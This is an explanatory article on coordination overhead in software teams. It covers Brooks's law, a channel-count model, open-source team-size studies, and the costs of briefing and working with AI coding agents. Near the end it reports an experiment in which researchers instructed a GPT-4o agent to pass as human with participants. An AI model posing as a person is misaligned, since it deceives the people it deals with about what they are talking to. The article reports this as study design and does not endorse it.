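# Coordination Overhead When AI Agents Join Human Teams

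## Why adding people to a project costs time

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and changing shared work, with limited human direction. In software development, an agent might read a bug report, search the code for the cause, write a fix, run the tests and submit the result. People and AI agents who work on the same product form a mixed team. Software teams, mixed or not, usually submit finished work as a pull request, a set of code changes to be checked before it joins the shared codebase. In a code review, someone other than the author reads the changes and either approves them or asks for further changes.

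Coordination overhead is the time and effort a team spends making its members' work fit together, as opposed to producing the work. It includes writing up and reviewing pull requests, meetings, status messages, explanations to new colleagues, and time lost when two people change the same file in incompatible ways. A person working alone has almost none. *Coordination as Linkage* (Kiesler, Wholey and Carley, 1994) uses software teams to discuss how individual productivity connects to group productivity. Overhead is a large part of why a tool or colleague that speeds up one member may speed up the team much less.

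Most measurements of coordination overhead come from software, largely because software teams keep unusually good records, with version-control systems that log the author and time of every change. A hospital ward or a law firm may coordinate quite differently, so the effects may differ in size there, even where the mechanisms are the same.

### Brooks's law and its three causes

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system and added programmers when the project fell behind. He later concluded that the extra people had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he generalized this into Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He called the law an outrageous oversimplification.

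Brooks objected mainly to using the man-month (here, person-month), the work one person does in one month, to measure the size of a job. The unit implies that twelve people working for one month are equivalent to one person working for twelve. The cost is the same either way, but the progress is the same only when workers can split a task without having to communicate with each other. Brooks wrote that this is true of reaping wheat and picking cotton, but not even roughly true of building large software systems. He gave three reasons.

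One reason adding people takes time is ramp-up, the period in which a new member learns the project with colleagues' help. Each newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals, the overall strategy and the plan of work. Nobody can split that learning among several people, so the total time it takes rises in proportion to the number of newcomers. The newcomer produces little while learning, and an experienced colleague produces less while teaching. Brooks's notes to the chapter, on O'Reilly's *Notes and References* page, record two estimates from managers of his day. V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories thought a large project could sustain growth of about 30 percent a year before the strain damaged its informal structure. F. J. Corbató of MIT warned that a long project should expect to lose and replace 20 percent of its people each year. At that rate, a team of fifty would train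 ten newcomers a year without growing.

Communication is another reason, and Brooks thought it was the worse one. If each part of a task must be coordinated separately with every other part, the coordination effort grows much faster than the team does. The arithmetic is below.

The last reason is that some work cannot be divided. Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. Debugging is often similar, because a programmer may not be able to find the next bug until someone has fixed the last one. Brooks's rule of thumb for a software schedule gave a third to planning, a sixth to coding, a quarter to testing components and a quarter to testing the whole system. Taken literally, this means that adding coders could shorten the schedule by at most a sixth, even if there were unlimited coders who needed no training or communication.

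Brooks's example shows how the causes combine. Suppose a manager estimates a job at 12 person-months and gives it to three people for four months, with a milestone at the end of each month. The team reaches the first milestone after two months instead of one. If only that first part was misjudged, 9 person-months of work remain with two months left, so the job needs four and a half people to finish on time. The manager adds two people to the original three.

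In the third month, one of the three experienced people stops the planned work to train the two newcomers, so training takes three person-months that nobody had estimated. The other two veterans do 2 person-months of the planned work. That leaves 7 person-months of work for five trained people with one month to go, so the project will miss its deadline. Even counting only the time lost to training, the manager would have had to add four people instead of two to meet it, and a team of seven needs a different organisation from a team of three.

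Brooks's arithmetic holds up to this point, but he also claimed that the enlarged team finishes just as late as the original three would have, and training time alone does not explain this. The original three would have finished the remaining 9 person-months of work in three months, at the end of month five. Five trained people finish their remaining 7 person-months in 1.4 months, which puts them about two and a half weeks ahead. To cancel that lead, the team has to lose about 3 more person-months. Brooks attributed the loss to re-dividing the work from three people to five, which destroys some of what is finished, and to longer system testing. He did not quantify either. If the work divides cleanly, the team of five still misses the deadline but finishes before the original three would have, at a higher cost. The strong form of the law depends on the time lost re-dividing the work, the loss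 people are least likely to estimate.

Empirical tests of Brooks' Law are rare. In *A fourth explanation to Brooks' Law*, Gren (2019) looked for research that examined it in detail and found one scientific article, by Hsia, Hsu and Kung in 1999. They concluded that a manager can add people to a project and still finish on time if they join early enough. Gren also describes exceptions from the writer Scott Berkun, who would consider adding a programmer late if that person already knew the code and was friends with half the team.

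Gren adds a further cause, from the psychology of groups. In a model by Susan Wheelan, members of a group first depend on the leader and try to feel safe, then quarrel over roles and goals, then settle into trust and structure, and only then work at full effectiveness. A new member pushes the group back to an earlier stage, and everyone has to renegotiate unwritten norms and roles. This is a plausible account of something managers recognise, but Gren offers no measurements of it in late software projects and proposes that someone collect them.

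### The arithmetic of channels

A communication channel is a pair of team members who may need to exchange information. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 channels, because each member can pair with n − 1 others and each pair counts once. Five people have 10 channels, ten have 45, and fifty have 1,225, so growing from five people to fifty multiplies the number of channels by more than 100.

The count says nothing yet about time. For that, suppose every channel is in use and that each one takes a fixed share c of a member's working time. A member of a team of n then spends c(n − 1) of the week keeping up with colleagues and has 1 − c(n − 1) left for producing. The output of the whole team, measured in units of what one undisturbed person would produce, is

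n(1 − c(n − 1)).

If c = 0.02, each person spends 48 minutes of a forty-hour week coordinating with each colleague, or a little under ten minutes a day.

| Team size | Channels | Share of each member's time left for producing | Team output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 92% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 45 | 82% | 8.2 |
| 25 | 300 | 52% | 13.0 |
| 26 | 325 | 50% | 13.0 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 2% | 1.0 |

If each person spends 2 percent of the week talking with each teammate, ten people do the work of 8.2 people working alone. Output peaks at the work of 13 people for a team of 25 or 26. In a team of fifty, everyone spends 98 percent of the week talking, so the team produces as much as one person working alone, and adding another member would reduce output to zero.

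For a manager, the change from one row to the next matters more than the totals. Adding one member to a team of n changes output by 1 − 2cn, which is the newcomer's full week minus the time the newcomer spends on the n colleagues and the time they spend on the newcomer. With c = 0.02, the eleventh member adds 0.6 of a person, the twenty-first adds 0.2, the twenty-sixth adds nothing, and the twenty-seventh reduces output. Even a busy and competent newcomer may therefore add little or nothing. Half of the loss comes out of colleagues' weeks, where it is hard to trace back to the hiring decision.

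Output peaks at a team size of n = (1 + c)/(2c), where c is the share of each person's time that one channel takes, and the peak output is close to 1/(4c). At c = 0.01, the best size is about 50 people, who do the work of about 25. At c = 0.05, it is 10 or 11 people, who do the work of 5.5. Halving the time each channel takes roughly doubles both the best team size and the peak output.

There are only rough indications of what c is in real teams. *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) cites an observational study by Perry and colleagues in which developers at a large organisation spent an average of 75 minutes a day in unplanned conversation, about 16 percent of an eight-hour day. That would match c = 0.02 if a typical developer talked with eight colleagues, or c = 0.01 if the same time were spread over sixteen.

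Time sheets from an eight-month telecommunications project undermine the idea of a fixed c. Group work, meaning meetings and unplanned work discussions, took up about 50 percent of working time in the first month and fell fairly steadily to about 10 percent in the last. People talk most while they are designing, so a team's overhead can change greatly during a project even if its size stays the same.

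The model also omits ramp-up and indivisible work, so it covers only one of Brooks's three causes. It assumes every conversation is between two people, whereas Brooks thought that meetings of three or more made matters worse than the pairwise count suggests. It leaves out waiting too. A developer who needs an answer from a colleague on leave loses days on that task while spending no time in conversation.

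The model's biggest assumption is that every pair of team members communicates. Real teams work hard to avoid this by splitting the product into parts with agreed boundaries, forming subteams, and passing messages through a lead, so the model overstates the communication burden on large teams. It also counts communication purely as a loss, though some conversations prevent errors or spare someone a week of redundant work. It therefore leaves out what a team loses when its members stop talking.

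### Output per head in larger groups

In 1913 Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, reported experiments in which people pulling a rope together exerted less effort per person than they did alone, and the shortfall grew with the size of the group. Psychologists call this the Ringelmann effect. Ivan Steiner supplied the standard vocabulary for it in 1972, defining a group's actual output as its potential output minus "process losses." These include coordination losses, as when people do not pull at the same moment, and motivation losses, as when each person eases off because nobody can see who is pulling hard.

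Output per person falls as more people pull on a rope, even though they have no codebase to learn and very little to discuss. When output per person falls in a large software team, part of the reason may therefore be that people are making less effort. It is hard to separate this from time spent learning the codebase and communicating by looking only at a record of code changes.

Two groups of researchers at ETH Zürich reached opposite conclusions when they studied the question in open-source software projects, where volunteers and paid staff work in public and anyone can download the full history of changes.

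Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. For each five-day window in a project's life, they compared the number of active developers with the number of commits (saved batches of changes). Output grew in proportion to the number of active developers raised to a power of about 4/3, so doubling the active developers multiplied output by about 2.5. For the Apache web server, the exponent was about 1.5, and doubling the active developers multiplied output by 2.8.

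There are two proposed explanations for the effect. Developers may stimulate one another, as when one person's commit exposes a bug or opens a possibility that prompts someone else's. Or the effect may arise because a few developers do most of the work in most open-source projects, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If the second explanation is right, nobody becomes more productive because others have joined, and a manager who adds two average people to a team of three would have no reason to expect the effect.

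Ingo Scholtes and colleagues studied 58 large projects with more than 30,000 developers and more than 580,000 commits. They counted everyone who had committed in the previous 295 days as part of the team, and measured output by the number of characters changed each week. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016), a reply to that work, reports that output per team member fell as team size to the power −0.86, so each member of a team twice as large produced about 45 percent less. Among members active in a given week, the exponent was −0.36, or about 22 percent less per doubling. Team size accounted for only 25 percent of the variation in the first fit and 8 percent in the second.

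Even with the steeper exponent, doubling a team cuts each person's output to 55 percent of its earlier level, so the team still produces about 10 percent more in total. Brooks's law in its strong form requires total output to fall or the finish date to move later, and output per person can fall a long way before that happens.

Maillart and Sornette replied that the disagreement was smaller than it looked. Their exponent fell as projects grew and hovered around 1 or lower once more than 30 to 50 developers were active, and Scholtes had deliberately chosen projects with more than 50 contributors. They also objected to using averages, because when a handful of people do most of the work, the presence or absence of one person can change the average contribution a lot.

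The choice of projects, small or big, explains only part of the gap between Sornette's rising returns and Scholtes's falling returns. In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) ran each team's method on the other team's projects. Sornette's method showed rising returns in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects, and Scholtes's method showed falling returns in 130 of the 159 Sornette projects they could trace.

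Gut and Goldman then found two artefacts. To reproduce Sornette's averages, they had to discard every 250-day period whose slope did not differ from zero at the 1 percent significance level, which removed the flat periods and raised the average. Without this filter, the number of projects with falling returns under Sornette's method rose from 4 to 30. Scholtes's method was biased the other way, toward falling returns. Developers often begin a public project by importing code they wrote earlier in private, so a tiny team seems to produce an enormous amount in its first weeks, and everything afterwards looks like decline. When Gut and Goldman dropped the first 330 days of each project, the number of projects with rising returns went from 29 to 76. After both corrections, with all the projects pooled, the two methods' shares of projects with rising returns still differed by about 49 percentage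 points, down from 99.

Part of the remaining difference probably comes from how each method counts team members. Sornette's method counts only people who committed within the same five days. A developer who spent those days teaching a newcomer or sitting in meetings adds to neither the team size nor the output, so the ratio doesn't reflect the overhead Brooks described. Scholtes's method overcounts members because it still includes people who left months ago.

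*Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), by a group including Gote, Mavrodiev and Scholtes, is the most careful of these studies. The group started with more than 125 million GitHub repositories, filtered out the inactive, personal and copied ones, and sampled evenly across team sizes from 2 to 1,711, which left 201 projects. They measured output in eight ways, from number of commits to changes in the complexity of the code, over periods of 42 weeks. Output per member fell with team size on all eight measures. Among teams with the same pattern of collaboration, doubling the size was associated with a 22 to 30 percent drop in output per member, which means total output would still rise by 40 to 56 percent.

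The pattern of collaboration mattered more than team size. Team size alone explained less than 15 percent of the variation in output per person, and adding two measures of collaboration raised that to about half. The first was the share of edits in which developers changed code that belonged to someone else. A higher share was associated with much lower output. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019), an earlier paper from the same line of work, treats such edits as a proxy for coordination overhead. The second measure was the number of colleagues whose code a developer edited, and developers with more such colleagues produced more. Gote and colleagues use this result to explain why some earlier studies found rising returns to team size. In small teams, the number of such colleagues grows with the team, so a sample of mostly small projects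 can make a benefit of collaboration look like a benefit of team size.

The channel model can also be checked against these figures. With c = 0.02, going from 10 people to 20 cuts output per head from 0.82 to 0.62, a fall of 24 percent, which is within the measured range. Going from 20 to 40 cuts it from 0.62 to 0.22, a fall of 65 percent, which is far outside that range. Gote and colleagues also found that the number of colleagues whose code a developer touches stops growing once a team passes about 50 people, so large teams evidently do not keep every channel open. The model describes a small group whose members all depend on one another fairly well, but for larger groups it gives an upper bound on the loss in output per head.

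None of this tests Brooks's claim, which was about late projects with a deadline. Most open-source projects have no deadline, and the amount of code changed per week is only a rough measure of progress toward a working product. The tools researchers use to extract such data add further uncertainty. In *Oops!... I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated three influential studies with four extraction tools. The broad conclusions of two studies held, but the conclusion of the third changed depending on the tool.

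### Delay, and conversations that never happen

Output per head doesn't measure waiting, the drawback of teamwork that people complain about most. Herbsleb and Mockus studied waiting in two departments of the telecommunications company Lucent. One had about 145 people in Britain, Germany and India, and the other had about 90 in the American Midwest and Ireland. Both ran all their work through modification requests, each for one specific change to the software. The researchers measured the time between the first and last code change for each request.

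In both departments, requests that involved two or more sites took about two and a half times as long as requests that stayed within one site. They took 12.7 days instead of about 5 in the first department, and 18 instead of 7 in the second. In a survey of the first department, the 92 respondents reported about as many delays from colleagues at their own site as from colleagues elsewhere, roughly two a month in each case, but local delays lasted 0.9 days on average and remote ones 2.4.

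Distance may delay work indirectly, by increasing the number of people involved. When Herbsleb and Mockus modelled the delay, they found that requests spanning several sites involved more people than comparable single-site requests, and that the number of people was strongly related to how long a request took. This looks like Brooks's communication overhead at the scale of a single change. The delay adds calendar time but may not waste working hours, because someone waiting two days for an answer from Germany usually has other work to do.

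Herbsleb and Grinter studied a geographically distributed project and found that such delays built up during integration, the hardest part, when separately produced pieces had to be combined into one working product. They blamed much of the trouble on the loss of informal conversation between sites.

*Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (Cataldo and Herbsleb, 2013) gives reasons to doubt that coordination problems can be solved just by dividing a product so that people working on different parts rarely need to talk. Requirements change during a project, new features cut across the boundaries between parts, and teams that own separate parts tend to overestimate their independence and stop talking, which leaves the remaining dependencies unmanaged.

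The researchers measured the problem by comparing who needed to coordinate with who actually did. They call the degree of match socio-technical congruence. They worked out who needed to coordinate from the dependencies between the pieces of code that developers were changing, and who actually did from evidence such as chat logs and comments on modification requests. They studied two very different projects. One was at a young data-storage company, with 114 developers in eight teams at three North American locations, and 8,257 modification requests completed over 39 months. The other was at an established maker of embedded software for cars, with 380 developers in 37 teams at eight sites in Europe and India, and 4,170 completed requests.

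Better matching was associated with higher productivity, and gaps in it with significantly more software failures. Both results held in the young company and in the mature one, which had much stricter processes. The evidence is observational, and poor management could plausibly explain both the missed conversations and the faulty code. Still, it is consistent with the finding by Gote and colleagues that developers who work on more colleagues' code produce more. Some of the communication that the channel model counts as loss is useful, and a team that sends fewer messages saves time only if it also has less to settle. Otherwise, it loses time later to faults in the product.

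### The same costs, or different ones

An AI agent may therefore add the same overhead as a person, less, or a different kind, depending on the cause. A human newcomer takes a teacher's time once and then stays, so ramp-up time for an agent depends heavily on whether it carries anything from one task to the next. For communication, the channel model counts time at both ends. The agent's end may take little of the team's time, but the person at the other end spends as much as before, or more if they must check what comes back. An agent may finish a single step faster, but it does not make indivisible work divisible, and someone still has to fit the pieces together. Gren's additional cause is the hardest to assess, because it is unclear whether a group renegotiates its roles for a member that has no standing in it.

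Even team size is hard to define once AI agents join a project. Every open-source study above identifies team members by their commits, and Gut and Goldman list the influence of commits from bots and AI agents as an open question. A project with four people and thirty agents could count as a team of four, which has 6 channels under the channel formula, or a team of thirty-four, which has 561.

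## Briefing an agent compared with training a newcomer

Anyone who takes on a task has to know the goal, the constraints, and what the project's members know but have never written down. A bug report usually covers the goal, and a contributing guide may cover the constraints. The unwritten knowledge is harder to hand over because people rarely notice that they are using it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) quote a developer who knew that one odd line of code had to stay for backwards compatibility and found this very hard to convey to a model.

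A human newcomer learns during ramp-up and keeps what they learn. An agent often starts each session with only the code, the task description and whatever files someone supplies, though this varies by product. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, lists five agents that treat every task as independent and five command-line tools, including Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, that keep some memory between sessions.

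A newcomer who lacks a fact will sometimes suspect it and ask. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes an agent that didn't know an unwritten rule and submitted tidy code that failed every test. The code contained no sign that there was more to find out. Whoever writes the briefing therefore has to work out in advance what the agent won't know.

### The break-even point

Suppose that training a newcomer takes 40 hours of colleagues' time, once, and that briefing an agent takes 15 minutes for every task. Briefing the agent takes less time in total until the 160th task, when the two are equal, and more after that. A newcomer who finishes four tasks a week reaches 160 tasks in 40 weeks.

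More generally, let T be the one-off time that colleagues spend training the newcomer and S the one-off time they spend preparing material for the agent. Let a and h be the briefing time per task for the agent and for the trained newcomer. The costs are equal at

N = (T − S)/(a − h)

tasks. If a trained newcomer needs as much briefing per task as the agent does, there is no break-even, and the agent stays cheaper for as long as S is less than T. The table keeps T at 40 hours and changes the other assumptions. All the figures are illustrative.

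| Assumption | One-off cost for the agent | Agent's briefing per task | Newcomer's briefing per task | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | none | 15 min | none | 160 tasks |
| The trained newcomer needs some briefing too | none | 15 min | 5 min | 240 tasks |
| The agent infers more from the code | none | 5 min | none | 480 tasks |
| Someone writes a reusable instruction file | 8 hours | 5 min | none | 384 tasks |
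| The same file needs a minute of upkeep per task | 8 hours | 6 min | none | 320 tasks |
| One task in five goes wrong for lack of a fact, and costs a colleague an hour | none | 27 min on average | none | 89 tasks |

The last row matters most in practice. A short briefing that leaves something out can take more effort overall than a long one, because it leads to repair work later that nobody counts as briefing.

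Stored memory works like the instruction file, except that the agent writes most of it, so people spend less time up front but have to check what it wrote. Either kind of material serves any number of agents, so eight hours of writing covers the fiftieth agent as well as the first, whereas the training effort Brooks describes rises with every newcomer. However, a trained newcomer can brief agents and train the next newcomer, which the formula does not count. It also leaves out the time people spend supervising agents while they run.

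A more capable agent needs less briefing only on what the code already implies. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that such an agent can infer more from code, but it cannot infer a decision that left no trace, or know that the team has since reversed a decision it did infer.

### Developers who already know the project

Becker and colleagues ran their trial at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss determined whether developers could use AI tools on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed.

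The researchers labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting for output, reviewing it and sitting idle. Across 44 recorded tasks, waiting took about 4 percent of the time, or roughly 5 minutes of a two-hour task, and reviewing and cleaning up took about 9 percent, or roughly 11 minutes.

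Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, so about 16 percent of the time on AI-allowed tasks was extra. Waiting and checking account for 13 percent, before subtracting any time the tools saved on coding and searching. If those 44 tasks were typical, prompting, idling and smaller items must have added more time than the tools saved.

It is unclear how much of the slowdown came from briefing. Developers complained that the tools lacked unwritten knowledge of the project, and one said that AI often behaves like a new contributor. That evidence comes from notes and interviews, and the trial was too small to separate this cause from four other likely ones, including unreliable output and very large codebases. The slowdown seems to have been greater on tasks where developers had the most prior experience, which fits the break-even reasoning. These developers had learned the project years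 earlier and could do the work from memory instead of briefing a tool.

They also misjudged how AI affected their working time. They predicted beforehand that AI would cut it by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed AI had cut it by 20 percent. A team that sets its own equivalent of the 15-minute figure without measuring will probably set it too low.

METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR calls this very weak evidence and thinks it probably understates the benefit. Some developers declined to take part because they did not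 want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they held back tasks they would not want to do by hand. Pay also fell from $150 an hour to $50, and people running several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. The 19 percent slowdown in the first trial applies to the tools of early 2025, and neither experiment covers the models of late 2026.

Anthropic (2025) studied its own engineers and researchers through a survey of 132 people, 53 interviews and 200,000 transcripts from its coding agent, Claude Code. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The agent's longest run of actions without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. Estimated task complexity rose over the same period from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale.

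If briefing time fell in proportion to turns, 15 minutes would become about 10, and the break-even would move from 160 tasks to about 240. This estimate is generous, since nobody timed the messages and one long, careful opening message can take as long to write as the three quick corrections it replaces.

The interviews suggest that briefing was still an obstacle for some kinds of work. "The cold start problem is probably the biggest blocker right now," said one engineer, referring to the knowledge of the team's code that Claude lacks by default. This engineer could have kept refining a prompt but preferred to do the work personally. Another rarely used Claude for tasks likely to take under ten minutes. Briefing time therefore sets a minimum size for tasks worth delegating, wherever the break-even point falls.

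Some senior engineers also said that junior colleagues brought them fewer questions because Claude now answered those questions. If so, AI is also reducing the newcomer's 40 hours. If the newcomer takes 20 hours and the agent takes 10 minutes per task, the two take equal time at 120 tasks, fewer than in the starting case. The respondents were not anonymous, many had volunteered, and their company sells Claude. Their estimate of a 50 percent productivity gain deserves little weight given METR's finding about self-assessment.

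### Standing instruction files

Teams can avoid repeating a briefing by writing it down once. An AGENTS.md file in a project's main directory gives coding agents the project's layout, build and test instructions, and conventions. Many agents load it at the start of every session, and Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md for the same purpose. More than 60,000 public repositories had such a file by early 2026.

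*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from a standard benchmark of bug reports and 138 new tasks from 12 less well-known projects whose developers had written their own instruction files for agents. Files generated by the agents lowered the success rate by 0.5 percent on the first set and 2 percent on the second, and raised running costs by 20 and 23 percent. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percent and costs by up to 19 percent. All of these changes in success rate were within the noise.

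The agents followed the instructions in the files, using one packaging tool 1.6 times per task when the file named it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Most of the generated files contained overviews of the codebase, but these did not help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps. Much of the extra cost came from the additional testing and exploring that the files prompted.

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result. They ran OpenAI's Codex on 124 small pull requests from 10 projects, with and without the file. With the file, median running time fell from 99 seconds to 70, and median output fell by 17 percent, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The median token total, including what the agent read, hardly changed. The researchers checked 50 results for obvious failures but did not test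 whether the code was correct.

The two studies conflict on how much a model writes when it is given a file. Gloaguen and colleagues measured 20 percent more reasoning tokens from GPT-5.2 when it had developer-written files. Lulla and colleagues used a coding version of the same model, so the difference may come from their tasks, which changed at most 100 lines in at most five files.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested two agents on three projects, with 288 scored runs. Claude Code passed 53 percent of its runs without a context file and 56 percent with one, while Codex passed 59 percent without one and 57 percent with one. In the near misses that Khatri inspected, the agents failed because of engineering errors, not because they lacked a fact that the file could have supplied. Khatri calculates that, with 15 to 17 tasks per agent, the study had only a 57 percent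 chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

A one-line warning in one project's AGENTS.md that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes did seem worth including. With it, Claude Code ran the whole suite less often and finished about 24 percent sooner. This result comes from five tasks and an analysis that Khatri had not planned in advance.

All three experiments probably understate the value of a good briefing, because many of the tasks already contained much of it. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model write detailed specifications for their 138 new tasks while it could see the finished fix, and Lulla and colleagues also generated their descriptions from the finished change. Khatri used the descriptions that came with finished pull requests. A real ticket is usually vaguer. The experiments measured the agent's time and running costs, but none timed a person writing, repeating or correcting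 a briefing, which is the time counted in the break-even.

Written context helps far more when the task depends on a team's choices. *Context-Augmented Code Generation* (2026) measured how often agents followed a team's recorded product decisions. The compliance rate was 49 percentage points higher for agents that could retrieve the decisions than for agents with only the code, and most of the gap came from decisions that the code did not show. The benchmark had only eight tasks in one repository. The agents with retrieval also wrote specifications and could ask for guidance midway, so retrieval may not explain the whole gap.

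Agents may also follow a configuration file less closely as a session goes on. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that compliance tended to fall as the agent wrote more code, and recommended automatic checks alongside the file.

### Memory across sessions

Memory here means notes from earlier sessions that the software feeds into later ones. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tests a case where agents need it. The test project had two interchangeable login modules, and the code did not show which one the team had chosen. Fresh agents without memory picked the wrong module every time, while agents with a note from the earlier session never did. A frontier model and a much smaller one gave identical results over five trials each, since reasoning alone could not reveal the team's choice.

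In *REM* (2026), a system that stores past runs and recalls them selectively cut the average time per task from 11.9 to 8.8 minutes and token costs by 17 percent. The stored material helped middling agents but lowered the success rate of the strongest ones by several points. *One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026) tested a narrower use of memory, reminding a small model of its own last finding within a task. The reminder did not help, since the model solved 47 of 98 tasks when it had one and 48 when it did not. About a fifth of the tasks also had a different outcome on a repeat run, so small memory experiments that try each task only once may be unreliable.

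In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 132 participants build two web applications with an agent over four sessions. One group's agent kept automatic notes, a second group shared a plain text file with the agent, and a third used MemoSync, which proposes what to remember, shows which notes the agent is using, and lets the person correct them. Average scores were 47.7, 51.1 and 59.8 percent, respectively. The agent working alone with no stored memory had averaged about 50 percent in calibration runs, so automatic notes produced no visible improvement.

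The MemoSync group was already ahead in the first session, when there was no earlier session to remember, so part of its gain must come from checking the agent's notes on the current task. Its members each inspected the memory about 70 times over the four sessions, against 7 to 9 times in the other groups, although the researchers detected no difference in working time or reported workload. On this evidence, managed memory improves the product in about the same human time, which is a different benefit from a shorter briefing.

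Earlier interviews with 12 developers show the problems that arise without such checks. Their instruction files had grown so long that they rarely read them in full, and 11 of the 12 could not confirm which rules the agent was following. Stale notes are a particular hazard because the agent acts on them as confidently as on current ones. The table above therefore includes upkeep.

### Decisions that stay in the session

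Briefings also grow because an agent starting a new session needs to know what was decided in earlier ones. Suppose an agent is working on a ticket for a new discount rule. Midway through, the person running the agent decides that one large customer will keep the old rule until its contract ends. The agent writes the exception and the team merges the code, but the ticket still describes the original request. Three months later, another agent or person finds an unexplained special case and has to guess whether it is a requirement or a mistake.

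A saved code change records the final edit but not the alternatives, the constraints or the reasons for rejecting other approaches. *Lore* (2026) calls this missing information the "Decision Shadow". Human programmers leave the same gap, but colleagues can often ask them about it. After an agent's session, colleagues can ask only the person who ran it, who may not have followed every choice.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured what is lost when one agent takes over from another. Across 75 benchmark tasks, they interrupted an agent at 181 points, such as the first edit or the first test result, and had a new agent continue from the same files. Some successors got only the code and the original task. Others also got the full log of the first agent's session, a free-form summary, or a structured note listing changed files, test results and open doubts.

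Successors with any record of the earlier work took 20 to 59 percent fewer steps, at the median, and read 42 to 63 percent fewer tokens than those without one. When the same model did both halves, the median fell from 99 steps to 41 with the full log and 53 with a summary. The summary added about 2,600 characters to the opening prompt, while the log added roughly 80,000. Success rates for that pairing rose less, from 46 percent to between 51 and 53 percent. The models were fairly small and available for anyone to download, and a stronger successor might reconstruct more of the earlier work without a record.

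These savings are in machine effort, and the notes recorded what an agent had done in the previous hour. The log would not include a reason that a person gave in a meeting. Still, the result suggests that the information needed for a good handoff is available more often with agents than with people, because an agent's session leaves a complete record, unlike a programmer's train of thought.

The difficulty is putting the useful part where the next worker will look. Brown (2026), in *The Handoff Problem*, points out that each agent keeps its notes on one person's machine or in one tool's memory, where a colleague with a different agent never sees them. Brown is building a product to fix this and so has an interest in the diagnosis, but the proposed check is easy to run. A team gives the last branch an agent built to whoever will work on it next, asks that person to write down the three most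 important decisions behind it without consulting anyone, and compares the list with what happened.

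## How people and agents communicate in mixed teams

After the briefing, a person and an agent keep exchanging messages as they work. In the channel model, coordination overhead consists entirely of the time these messages take. The number of messages is a poor measure of that overhead.

### Making advertisements with a person or an agent

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many ads as possible for a think tank's annual report, using a shared editing window with a chat panel. Participants earned $9 and a chance at $100 prizes that depended on the number and quality of their ads.

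The sessions took place in October 2024, and the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024. Every ten seconds the software prompted the model to act or wait. The agent could send a message, edit the text, pick a stock image or generate a new one, but only the person could submit an ad. The researchers did not tell participants what kind of partner they had, and they instructed the agent to pass as human, but in a survey after the task, 94.5 percent of the people who had worked with it identified it as an AI.

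| Average | With a person | With an agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages each participant sent | 22 | 35 | +56% |
| Direct edits each participant made to the ad text | 1,410 | 380 | −73% |
| Share of the text that the partner wrote | 50% | 58% | +17% |
| Ads per person | 3.9 | 5.8 | +50% |
| Ads per team | 7.6 | 5.8 | −24% |

The averages for messages and edits follow from the differences and percentages that Ju and Aral report. The figure in the third row has to be 50 percent because two people's shares of their joint text always average half. The 58 percent may be a little high, because Ju and Aral credited the agent with any text that appeared more than ten characters at a time, which could include text the person pasted in.

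The bottom two rows describe the same ads. Two people working together made more ads than one person with an agent, but fewer than two people would have made if each had worked with an agent. The 50 percent gain is per person.

Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so this gain mixes the agent's help with the effect of not having a human partner. If a person working alone would have finished five ads, a human partner reduced each participant's output by 1.1 ads and the agent raised it by 0.8. If the lone worker would have finished 5.8, the agent added nothing, and the whole gain came from avoiding the output lost when working with another person. Human pairs also had an extra step, because both people had to confirm each submission. However, the researchers excluded 83 sessions, 14 percent of the human pairs, in which one partner did not finish. The table therefore leaves out one advantage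 of the agent, which is that it does not drop out.

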